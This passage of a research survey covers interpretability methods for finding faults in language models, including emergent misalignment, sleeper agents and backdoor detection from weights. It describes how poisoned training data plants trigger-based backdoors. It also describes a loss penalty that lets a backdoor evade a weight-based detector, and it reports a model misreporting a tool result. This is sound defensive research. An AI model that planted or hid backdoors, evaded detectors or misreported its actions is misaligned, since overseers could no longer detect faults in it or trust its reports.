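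Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that use similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then tested each probe, unchanged and at the same layer, on two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek's larger model R1.

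Tsatsos scored the probes by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. The changes were also small, and mostly gains, on 1,974 requests from a different source.

This happened even though the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°. For the distilled models, a simple geometric calculation predicts that an old probe will keep 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe trained on the successor gets, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it would not weaken the probe. Unrelated directions, such as one for prompt length, turned by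 similar amounts, so distillation seems to move many directions without making them useless.

The cut-offs transferred less well. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous in the base models, and 38% to 68% of the same requests in the distilled models. The probes were also less impressive on the second set of requests even before the transfer, where a classifier that saw only the words reached an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the weakest probe and 0.84 for the best. The transferred probes were thus partly detecting alarming language.

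Tsatsos didn't alter any activations, so his results concern reading a model, not repairing it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested steering with directions trained to improve mathematical reasoning, and much less carried over. In the cases reported for Qwen and Llama, directions trained on a chat or maths version of a model gave the base model between 28% and 74% of the improvement it got from directions trained on the base model itself. Evidently, a direction can remain readable after fine-tuning but lose a good part of its effect.

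### The misaligned persona

The best-known fault shared by many fine-tuned versions of one model is the feature OpenAI found behind emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on wrong answers in nine areas, including health, law, car maintenance and programming. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

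OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compares these versions using a single sparse autoencoder, trained on the base model underlying GPT-4o before any chat training. This approach assumes that later training does not scramble the model's internal coordinates. Using the ranking and steering described earlier, the researchers narrowed the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents to the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly.

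One latent, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" or "misaligned persona" latent, is most active in ordinary web text on quotations from morally dubious characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 57%. The rise in its activation also separated all the misaligned versions from all the well-behaved ones. The researchers selected it using a ranking based only on the nine versions trained on blatantly wrong answers. It also identified the versions trained on subtly wrong answers, which is good evidence of transfer.

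The latent even identified some models before they failed the test. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, it was already clearly more active, though the model gave no misaligned answers. In the health data, misaligned answers became noticeable only when about a quarter of the examples were bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% for misalignment on the same test. A developer who had located the fault in one fine-tuned version could therefore have been warned about another.

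The toxic persona is a shared part of the faults in these versions, but each version seems to add parts of its own. Subtracting the latent's direction almost eliminated misalignment in the version trained on insecure code, but OpenAI reports that a good deal remained in the one trained on bad legal advice. Blatantly wrong training answers also activated latents for sarcasm, while subtly wrong ones activated a latent for understatement.

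A smaller search found similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on bad medical advice, including features for villains, cruelty and sarcasm. One Llama feature was most active on prompts that ask the model to play an evil character with no rules, and GPT-4o's toxic persona latent also responds strongly to such prompts. Removing ten features from one layer lowered misalignment in both models but didn't eliminate it. Good medical advice also strengthened many of the same features, though less, so a rise in their activation is weaker evidence of a fault in these models than it was in GPT-4o.

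The features that controlled misbehaviour were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 of Llama's 32 layers and layers 11 to 15 of Qwen's 28. In this case, both families had the same kind of feature, but at only roughly the same relative depth. The researchers had to train new autoencoders and repeat the search for each model.

### One direction in several fine-tunes

Repairing one model with a direction taken from another is stronger evidence of transfer than finding a feature active in several models. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues tested such a repair on versions of Qwen2.5 that different fine-tuning had made misaligned. According to Syed, they extracted a direction from one version and used it to remove misaligned behaviour from others.

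*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests whether the relevant directions can be found before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including medicine and programming, these differences lay in a small set of directions, and the four sets largely overlapped.

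He then examined three published versions of the model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the shifts scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

When Nadaf removed the directions he had found in the original model from an already misaligned version, its misalignment fell by 36% (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). Removing random directions had no effect. The directions found before the fault existed were therefore specific to it, but accounted for only about a third of it. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, but the model also stopped learning the bad advice in its training data, perhaps because it could no longer represent a reckless speaker. Three attempts to remove the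 misaligned disposition by editing the weights after fine-tuning failed.

These experiments all trained models on wrong or reckless answers. Fine-tuning the same model on other data can produce a different fault. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on advice that was good in its context, such as telling scientists to keep and share their research data. The models then gave similar advice about mobile app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%.

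Training on examples from animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, similarly damaged answers about equality between men and women but had a much smaller effect on answers about privacy. In Qwen3-8B, misalignment reached 29.2% on questions about gender equality and 3.6% on privacy. The researchers isolated a separate direction for each subject. None of the models gave more than 2% misaligned answers on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so a developer who looked only for a toxic persona might well find nothing wrong with them. When models share starting weights, a developer can check the location of an earlier fault, but a new fault may come from somewhere else.

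### When to draw a new map

The most direct comparison between models that share a base model and models that don't comes from Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Tsatsos reports that directions for detecting the trigger carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals as long as they came from the same base model, but not to a different base model.

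This suggests that a fault map, meaning a record of the components or directions behind a failure, is worth trying first on anything fine-tuned from the same base model. After a new pretraining run, a developer should expect to need a new map. For Qwen's minus sign, someone who fine-tunes the chat model again should start with layer 78. If Alibaba pretrains a replacement, the old map would at most be a reason to start in the last quarter of the network.

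The rule has exceptions even within one line of models. Tsatsos summarises earlier results in which autoencoders trained on the base version of Mistral-7B described its chat version almost as well as autoencoders trained on the chat version, while those trained on the base version of the first Gemma 2B described its chat version poorly. Some methods of chat training also seem to give a model a new mechanism for refusing requests.

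It is hard to say how much fine-tuning it takes to make a map fail, because none of these experiments keeps fine-tuning one model until that happens. Among Tsatsos's models, the activations of versions trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed, with a cosine similarity to the base model's of at least 0.9998. The distilled models' activations had changed much more, with similarities between 0.79 and 0.96, and the probes still worked.

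Tsatsos found no clear relation between how far a direction turns and how much a probe's accuracy changes, so a developer cannot use a cutoff angle to decide when to stop trusting the map. The developer has to test the map at each new version, and the test depends on how the map is used. Testing a probe requires only labelled requests, which can be reused every time. To test a direction meant for repair, the developer needs a model that misbehaves, so that the direction's effect can be compared with that of random directions of the same length.

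## Searching for faults in the weights without observing failures

Behaviour-free localisation means naming the faulty part of a model without having observed the model fail. OpenAI came close with its toxic persona latent, which was more active in some fine-tuned models that had not yet given a misaligned answer. But the researchers had found the latent by studying other versions that did misbehave. A developer with a new model and no record of failures in related models needs a method that works without such examples.

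Such methods differ in how much they depend on behaviour. If we call the model under examination the suspect, there are three grades of independence:

- An ordinary-input method runs the suspect, but only on text that nobody chose to make it fail.
- A reference method never runs the suspect. It compares the suspect's weights with those of other models.
- A suspect-only method uses the suspect's weights and nothing else.

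Someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger may not want to run it before checking it, which rules out methods that run the model on ordinary inputs. If they don't know which base model it came from, many methods that compare it with a reference model won't help either. Several of the methods below can indicate only that a model is probably faulty, which is useful but doesn't locate the fault.

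### Backdoors

Researchers mostly test these methods on backdoors, like the one that made a network read digits with a white square as 7s. An attacker typically plants a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Each pairs a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants, called the payload.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often suggested a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the models learned to answer Lima anyway. Poisoned models also learned to agree with the wrong suggestion when a question began with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". They did so almost every time the trigger was present, and otherwise did about as well as clean models.

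Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal this. The trigger is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six billion billion possible phrases of that length.

Backdoors make a good test because the failure is hidden from the person using the method, but the researcher who planted it can check the answer. They are also a practical worry, since many people use models that somebody else trained. In July 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

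A planted backdoor is also easier to look for than most faults. It has one specific cause, and it often enters through fine-tuning, so a clean base model may be available for comparison. Qwen's wrong minus sign has neither advantage, so success with backdoors doesn't show that the same methods would find faults like that.

### Directions in the weight difference

Let ΔW be the weight difference for one matrix, meaning the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms, called its singular value decomposition:

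ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along the direction v and changes the output along the direction u. The number σ is its strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. An edit by ROME, the fact-editing method described earlier, is a single term of this kind.

A backdoor might stand out in this sum. If gradient descent adjusts a matrix to change its output for only one input, v, each step adds some vector multiplied by vᵀ, so the total change is a single term, however many steps there are. Poisoned examples aren't identical, but they share a trigger, so their effect might be concentrated in a few strong terms.

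*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this idea in a method called WeightWatch. In each layer, the method takes the 20 strongest output directions from the attention heads' output matrix and 20 from the MLP's. It runs the suspect model on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. For example, if the similarity to one direction stays between −0.10 and 0.25 in these conversations, and a token in a new prompt reaches 0.60, WeightWatch flags the prompt.

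This rule limits false alarms in a way one can calculate. When the nth ordinary conversation arrives, its chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction is 1/n, and its chance of setting a new minimum is also 1/n. With t directions,

false positive rate ≤ 2t/n

approximately. A 32-layer model has 1,160 directions if one leaves out the last three layers, as the researchers do. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1% for backdoored models, perhaps because one odd conversation tends to be extreme along many directions at once.

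Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine groups of models that were meant to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of attacks in eight of the groups, and the researchers give this range as their overall result. In the ninth, it flagged 27% of the triggered prompts, or 67% when it was also given the model's answers. They attribute these lower rates to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and so also appeared in ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rates rose only to 53% and 70%, so common trigger words seem to explain only part of the problem.

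The weights were more informative here than activations. In one model, a standard analysis of activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will usually have no triggered prompts. The researchers also measured how much each prompt's activations differed between the base and fine-tuned models. On five models, this caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, compared with at least 98.7% for WeightWatch. Fine-tuning had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, which changes activations too. Examining separate directions can distinguish this change from a backdoor, which isn't possible from the total size of the change alone.

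WeightWatch is an ordinary-input method that detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it, usually before the model has written a word. The conversations that set the normal ranges must not contain the trigger, because otherwise its effect would count as normal.

An audit before release, by contrast, can reveal a trigger only if at least one conversation in the collection being searched contains it. Zhong and Raghunathan look at the conversations in the collection with the most extreme similarity to each direction, hoping to see what fine-tuning taught the model.

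They tried this audit on three chat models with a million conversations, and had a language model summarise the extreme ones. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, but for only one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the weight difference had pointed to a habit in Qwen that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had documented.

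However, the number of directions is only a rough guide. OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji four times as often. Between 2% and 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples concerned politics, but none of the direction summaries mentioned it.

Results also varied for unlearned topics, which resemble ordinary faults more than a fixed phrase does because a user can raise a topic in many ways. WeightWatch flagged 95% of conversations about unlearned content in one model, 91% in another and 36% in a third, with false positive rates of up to 1.8%. Directions that detect a topic well do not always work well for steering. The model with the 91% rate, which had unlearned the Harry Potter books, was the most resistant to steering, while the model with the 36% rate responded well. Removing some of the directions from that model's activations restored 77% of its original score on a test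 of the biology knowledge that its developers had tried to erase.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method uses the weights to estimate, without running the suspect model, how strongly fine-tuning changed its response to each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained an early layer to detect "ledger", the change in that layer's weights should have a large effect on the vector for "ledger" and a smaller effect on most others.

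For each token k and layer l, let x be the vector that the layer typically receives when it processes the token. The raw score is

raw score of k at layer l = average length of ΔW x

where the average is over the matrices that read from the residual stream in one half of the layer, either the attention heads or the MLP. ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model. To obtain x, Khilar ran the base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the results can be reused for every later suspect.

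The raw scores are almost useless on their own. Khilar ranked all the tokens by raw score in two clean models that had been fine-tuned separately from the same base, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score highly in any fine-tuned version because of the base model's geometry, whether or not there is a backdoor. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores the same token gets in clean fine-tunes:

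standard score = (raw score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

Suppose one token has a raw score of 8.0, a clean mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standard score is (8.0 − 7.9)/0.5, or 0.2. Another token has a raw score of 5.0, a clean mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standard score is (5.0 − 4.0)/0.2, or 5. The second token is the suspicious one, even though a ranking by raw score would put it below the first.

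In three backdoored models where Khilar tried both versions, the standard scores identified the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

The method scans five of the first nine layers, keeps each token's highest standard score and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger". It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The training data contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" paired with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding unusual opening phrases.

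This result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing before inventing the test phrases. However, the 14 models contained only six different phrases, and the two used in GPT-2-medium had already influenced the choice of layers to scan.

Naming a trigger word without running the suspect model is impressive, but it doesn't locate the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the scan skips every other layer. But when Khilar reset whole layers, starting from the first, it took 7, 9 and 15 layers to stop the behaviour in three models, and no block of four layers was necessary for it. In another model, further training on harmless examples had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked a trigger token first. The method detects a mark left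 by training, which is an even weaker basis for a repair than the tracing effects discussed earlier.

The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all, but an unusual training recipe can cause false alarms. Two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded the alarm threshold. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight difference to a typical size, none of the six exceeded the threshold.

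This is a preprint by a single author, and none of the models has more than about 0.5 billion weights. They all learned the same artificial task with the same payload, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar cites another method, which runs the suspect model, that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Khilar did not test the two methods on the same models.

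### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

Trigger reading needs clean fine-tunes for comparison but no poisoned ones. Other reference methods learn to recognize backdoors from models already labelled as clean or poisoned.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, apply this approach to adapters, the small additions to the weights that LoRA trains, which people share as separate files. For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, the researchers calculate five statistics of the adapter's change to the weights:

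- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of the change;
- σ₁ as a share of all the singular values added together;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

Suppose one adapter has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. Both sets add up to 10, but the largest value's share is 0.8 in the first adapter and 0.4 in the second, and the entropies are 0.64 and 1.09. One would expect the first pattern if a simple rule, such as "write HACKED whenever this trigger appears", dominated the change.

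The five statistics for each of the four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers trained a separate simple classifier for each model family (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, at 2 to 3 billion weights), using these numbers from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier then correctly sorted all 100 new adapters from its family, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

The test was easier than it sounds, because the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the training set and the new clean ones came from datasets that were also in it. The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier recognises new copies of known attacks. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean nearly 600 false alarms on a site with 10,000 clean adapters.

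The classifier has to be retrained for each model family because the most informative statistic differs. The best single statistic for separating the two groups was kurtosis in Llama, entropy in Gemma and the share of the largest singular value in Qwen. Adapters for the same base model resembled one another more than poisoned adapters for different models did, and no single pattern marked a backdoor in every model.

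For Llama, they also compared the strongest output direction in the late layer with the output vectors of the vocabulary tokens. When the trigger had appeared in 5% of the training examples, words related to "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average among the tokens the direction promotes. At 1%, they were usually missing from the top 20. Khilar found the trigger in early-layer matrices that read from the residual stream, whereas here the payload appeared in a late-layer matrix that adds to the stream. That would make sense if the model recognises the trigger early and produces the payload late, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

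Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, compare individual weights instead of summary statistics. Using labelled models with the same architecture, they select up to 1,000 weights whose values best distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, then train a simple classifier on those weights. The method generally needs about 50 labelled models. In five of six TrojAI contests, its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 (0.5 is chance).

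Most of those contests used models fine-tuned from a shared base, so a weight in a given position had a similar role in each model. In a separate competition, every model started from random weights. Comparing weights position by position gave an AUC of 1.00 on one of its four image tasks, but only 0.44, 0.54 and 0.71 on the others. Sorting each matrix's weights by size before comparing them raised the three lower figures to 0.90, 0.87 and 1.00.

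This would be expected if training from a new seed puts the neurons in a different order. Sorting removes the effect of the order, but it also discards which neuron each weight belongs to, so the classifier can detect that a retrained model is probably poisoned but not where. Sorting made the results worse for three sets of models fine-tuned from a shared base. The AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80 in one set and from 0.98 to 0.81 in another. Position is therefore informative when models share starting weights and mostly noise otherwise.

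Huster and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on one type of trigger could detect another. It could in small networks that recognise clothing, with an AUC of at least 0.83 after sorting. In the sixth TrojAI contest, where the triggers and models differed more between training and testing, its AUC was 0.52.

### The suspect's weights alone

The following table places the methods on the scale of independence:

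| Method | Grade | Other models needed | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Ordinary-input | The base model | Suspicious inputs |
| Trigger reading (Khilar) | Reference | The base model and several clean fine-tunes | A word from the trigger |
| Adapter statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Reference | 500 labelled adapters for each base model | Clean or poisoned |
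| Weight classifier (Huster and colleagues) | Reference | About 50 labelled models | Clean or poisoned |

The last two methods don't require anyone to observe the suspect model failing, but they rely on labelled adapters and models, so someone must already know that other models fail, and how. No labelled examples exist for a new type of backdoor.

None of the four works from the suspect model alone. Zhong and Raghunathan tried WeightWatch without a base model by decomposing the fine-tuned weights themselves, although they still had to run the suspect model to set the normal ranges. On five models for which the original method had been almost perfect, this version flagged between 6% and 100% of triggered prompts, with false positive rates of about 10%. In two of the five, it flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones. They suspect that noise left over from the models' random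 starting weights caused the poor results.

A cruder test is to look at how large the weights are, on the theory that a poisoned model must react strongly to a small trigger. Huster and colleagues tried this on image-recognition models from a TrojAI contest. The average sizes for clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a cut-off did no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the sizes of all the matrices in labelled models reached 64% accuracy. The sizes therefore contain some information about the backdoor, but interpreting it requires other models. Researchers have also proposed looking for outliers among a model's weights, which could in principle work without other models.

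### Larger models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models for which reference models are available, and much less well on large, complex ones. One of the programme's teams trained a classifier on statistics calculated from the weights, much as with the adapters. The method's AUC was at least 0.95 in five of seven contests, but 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in one of three contests on malware detectors. When the team kept the dataset and trigger fixed, accuracy fell as the models got larger.

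A backdoor may be harder to detect in a large model because it can be spread over many small weight changes, whereas in a small model it requires large changes to a few weights. The evidence for this is indirect, because models of different sizes often differ in architecture too, and larger models provide more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting noise. But other results are consistent with the trend. On one language task, Huster and colleagues' classifier did worse on the most complex of three models. Khilar cites a detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

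The TrojAI teams' main alternative was trigger inversion, which runs the suspect model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew. A form of trigger inversion reached an AUC of 0.93 in the object-detection contest where Huster and colleagues' AUC was 0.52. The method depends on observing behaviour, because it has to produce the failure to find the trigger. Reese and colleagues say that today's large language models have too many possible inputs for such searches to be feasible.

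An adversary who knows the detector can train a model to evade it, so good results against attackers who don't know the detector may not last once it is in use.

TrojAI also found faults that nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such faults natural Trojans and report that some of the programme's methods can help find them.

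Natural faults are harder to find from a weight difference, because a fault that the base model shares, such as Qwen's push towards a minus sign, largely cancels out. Nobody has a set of Qwens trained without that push to use as a reference instead.

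## Whether a fault can be identified with no reference to behaviour

The lack of reference models for Qwen's minus sign may be only a practical difficulty, since someone with enough money could train Qwen many times. A sceptic could argue that the problem goes deeper:

1. To call a component faulty, one needs a standard for what it should do.
2. The standard is either the behaviour someone wants from the model or a reference that shows what belongs at the component's location.
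3. If locations change from one training run to the next, no other run can supply that reference.
4. So, if locations do change, nobody can identify a faulty component without referring to behaviour.

A search for a fault can refer to behaviour even if nobody has observed a failure. A developer who searches an untested model for backdoors hasn't seen it fail, but she is looking for a phrase that makes the model do something its owner doesn't want. The argument is therefore compatible with behaviour-free localisation, which requires only that nobody has observed the model fail. It does imply that someone with no idea what a model was supposed to do couldn't find a faulty component in it.

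### Which locations change

The need for a standard when identifying a fault seems hard to dispute. Layer 78 of Qwen pushes towards a minus sign whether a minus is right or wrong, and nothing in its weights marks the wrong case as a mistake. The claim that locations change is true only for some meanings of "location".

Specific locations, such as head 3 of layer 5 or a particular direction in the residual stream, change between seeds because the numbering and orientation are arbitrary. Depth is more stable, but "the last quarter of the network" covers twenty layers of Qwen and is too vague to establish what any one component should be doing.

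A location could also be a role, such as "the heads that attend to the preceding token". Researchers can match roles between runs by comparing attention patterns or activations on ordinary text, without looking at what either model writes. Another run could then serve as a reference for any part that has a counterpart in it. Many attention heads seem to have counterparts, but few neurons do. Among models fine-tuned from the same base model, even addresses mostly stay the same, so a reference is easy to find.

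The sceptic is therefore right that locations don't hold across models trained from different seeds, but wrong about fine-tuned versions of one model. Even without the claim about locations, the sceptic would still have a good argument, because a reference shows what is usually at a location but not whether it should be there.

### Unusual parts and bad parts

Khilar's method reads a trigger from the weights by comparing a suspect model with clean fine-tunes. It scores each token by how much more strongly the suspect model's weight changes act on it than the clean fine-tunes' changes do. Calling those fine-tunes clean already depends on a judgement about behaviour, since someone has to decide that the models, or the data behind them, are acceptable.

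An unusual model isn't necessarily faulty. Khilar's false alarms came from harmless models trained with an unusual learning rate. Rescaling removed those false alarms, but it wouldn't help with a harmless model that has learned something unusual. Suppose a company trains its model to answer in French whenever a message begins with "Version française:". The early layers would probably change their response to "française" much as a poisoned model's layers change their response to a trigger. Whether this behaviour is a backdoor depends on whether the model's owner asked for it.

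Conversely, a bad model needn't look unusual. Khilar tested an attacker who knows the scoring formula and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of (length of ΔW x)²

Here ΔW x is the quantity that the method scores, calculated for the trigger token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore discourages the changes that the method detects. For two triggers and four values of λ, the backdoor still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before. The method reported a trigger token for both models trained without the penalty and for none of the eight trained with it. The weights of all eight still contained evidence of the trigger, which ranked first at at least one site in each model. Reporting the top candidate at each site would have caught it, but the number of false alarms this would produce is unknown.

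Comparison also misses any fault that the reference models share, such as the push towards minus that Qwen's chat model inherited. So if locations were completely stable, developers could more easily recognise a known fault in a new model, but comparing runs would not help them find an unknown fault that all the runs shared.

### Labelled features and training history

Inspecting features directly, such as checking whether an autoencoder feature labelled "deception" is active, might remove the need for comparison with a reference model. Developers already have tools of this general type. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that simple probes can detect when a sleeper agent is about to behave dangerously. In December 2025 it described Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer plain-language questions about activations, which it had tested on uncovering misalignment introduced by fine-tuning.

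A label such as "deception" still gets its meaning from inputs and outputs, although these may be ordinary text or another model's answers. Researchers name an autoencoder's features by looking at the text that activates them and the tokens they promote, and they train probes on examples that someone has already sorted. Both methods can locate a fault without reference to the behaviour of the model in question, since nobody has to see it fail.

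A developer can't identify a fault from a deception feature alone. A model needs some representation of deception to summarise a detective novel or warn a user about a scam, so the presence of such a feature doesn't show that the model is faulty. Its activity can also mislead, as when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result and the deception features became active only afterwards. To call the activity a fault, a developer has to know whether the model is deceiving someone who wanted the truth.

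The selected-effect account of function is another possible standard. A developer could in principle apply it using the training record, without testing the finished model. But that record shows how well the model's outputs matched its training text, so the standard still depends on the model's past behaviour. By this standard, components that repeat a common misconception in that text would also count as working correctly.

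### Choosing the location before training

All these objections concern what one can learn from a network that has already been trained. A developer could instead decide before training where a capability will be located. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this.

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example. At chosen points in the network, it replaces an activation a with

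m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) is the same number as a, but the training algorithm treats it as a constant. The two parts always add up to a, so the model's prediction is unaffected. The gradient that flows back through this point, however, is multiplied by m. If a is 5 and the gradient is −0.2, the next layer receives 5 whether m is 1 or 0. With m = 1, the gradient of −0.2 continues to the earlier weights. With m = 0 it stops, and the example can't change those weights through this activation. The developer chooses m for each type of data and each part of the network.

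Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. They used masks to send the updates for digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and those for 5 to 9 to the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone, which could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied over 20 runs. The location stayed the same when training started from a new seed because the masks had fixed it.

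They also gave a language model with 303 million weights a residual-stream direction with a known meaning. During training, they let predictions of the word "California" send gradients through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California. The tokens most closely aligned with the dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed there.

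They call this spread to related material "absorption". Once a region has learned something useful from the routed examples, it also helps with similar examples that nobody labelled. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the same thing.

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone did not cleanly separate virology from other knowledge. They then briefly trained the model on web text to repair it, and tried to restore the virology with two examples. After this, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the biology text,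 but only 0.03 above it on web text. The difference was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the neurons had held more than those words.

### Modular pretraining

Later methods separate capabilities more cleanly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) masks the gradients of the weights rather than the activations, and does so in every layer. The paper reports that this does less harm to the knowledge the developer wants to keep. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering the articles did, at any given level of general knowledge.

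The largest test so far is Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add a small module to every MLP layer for each subject they want to isolate:

output of layer = core(input) + sum of the active modules(input)

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and a random module sometimes takes part so that the core works with or without it. After training, the developer removes virology by switching off its modules.

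The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The researchers compared the model with five others, each trained from scratch on data that left out at least three of the subjects. The single modular model closely matched all five using about a fifth of the training compute, with at most 10% more active weights in its MLP layers.

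Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that a model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, switching off the module for stories about deadlines gave a ratio of 0.61 on those stories. A model that had never trained on them still scored 0.65, because much of what helps predict stories about deadlines can be learned from other stories. So the module holds what is specific to its subject, while the core provides much of the ability to predict these stories.

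The labels don't need to be complete. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, the ratio on switched-off subjects was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. Filtering treated unlabelled virology text as general text, so the whole model learned from it. Absorption may explain the modular model's advantage, but the researchers haven't tested this directly.

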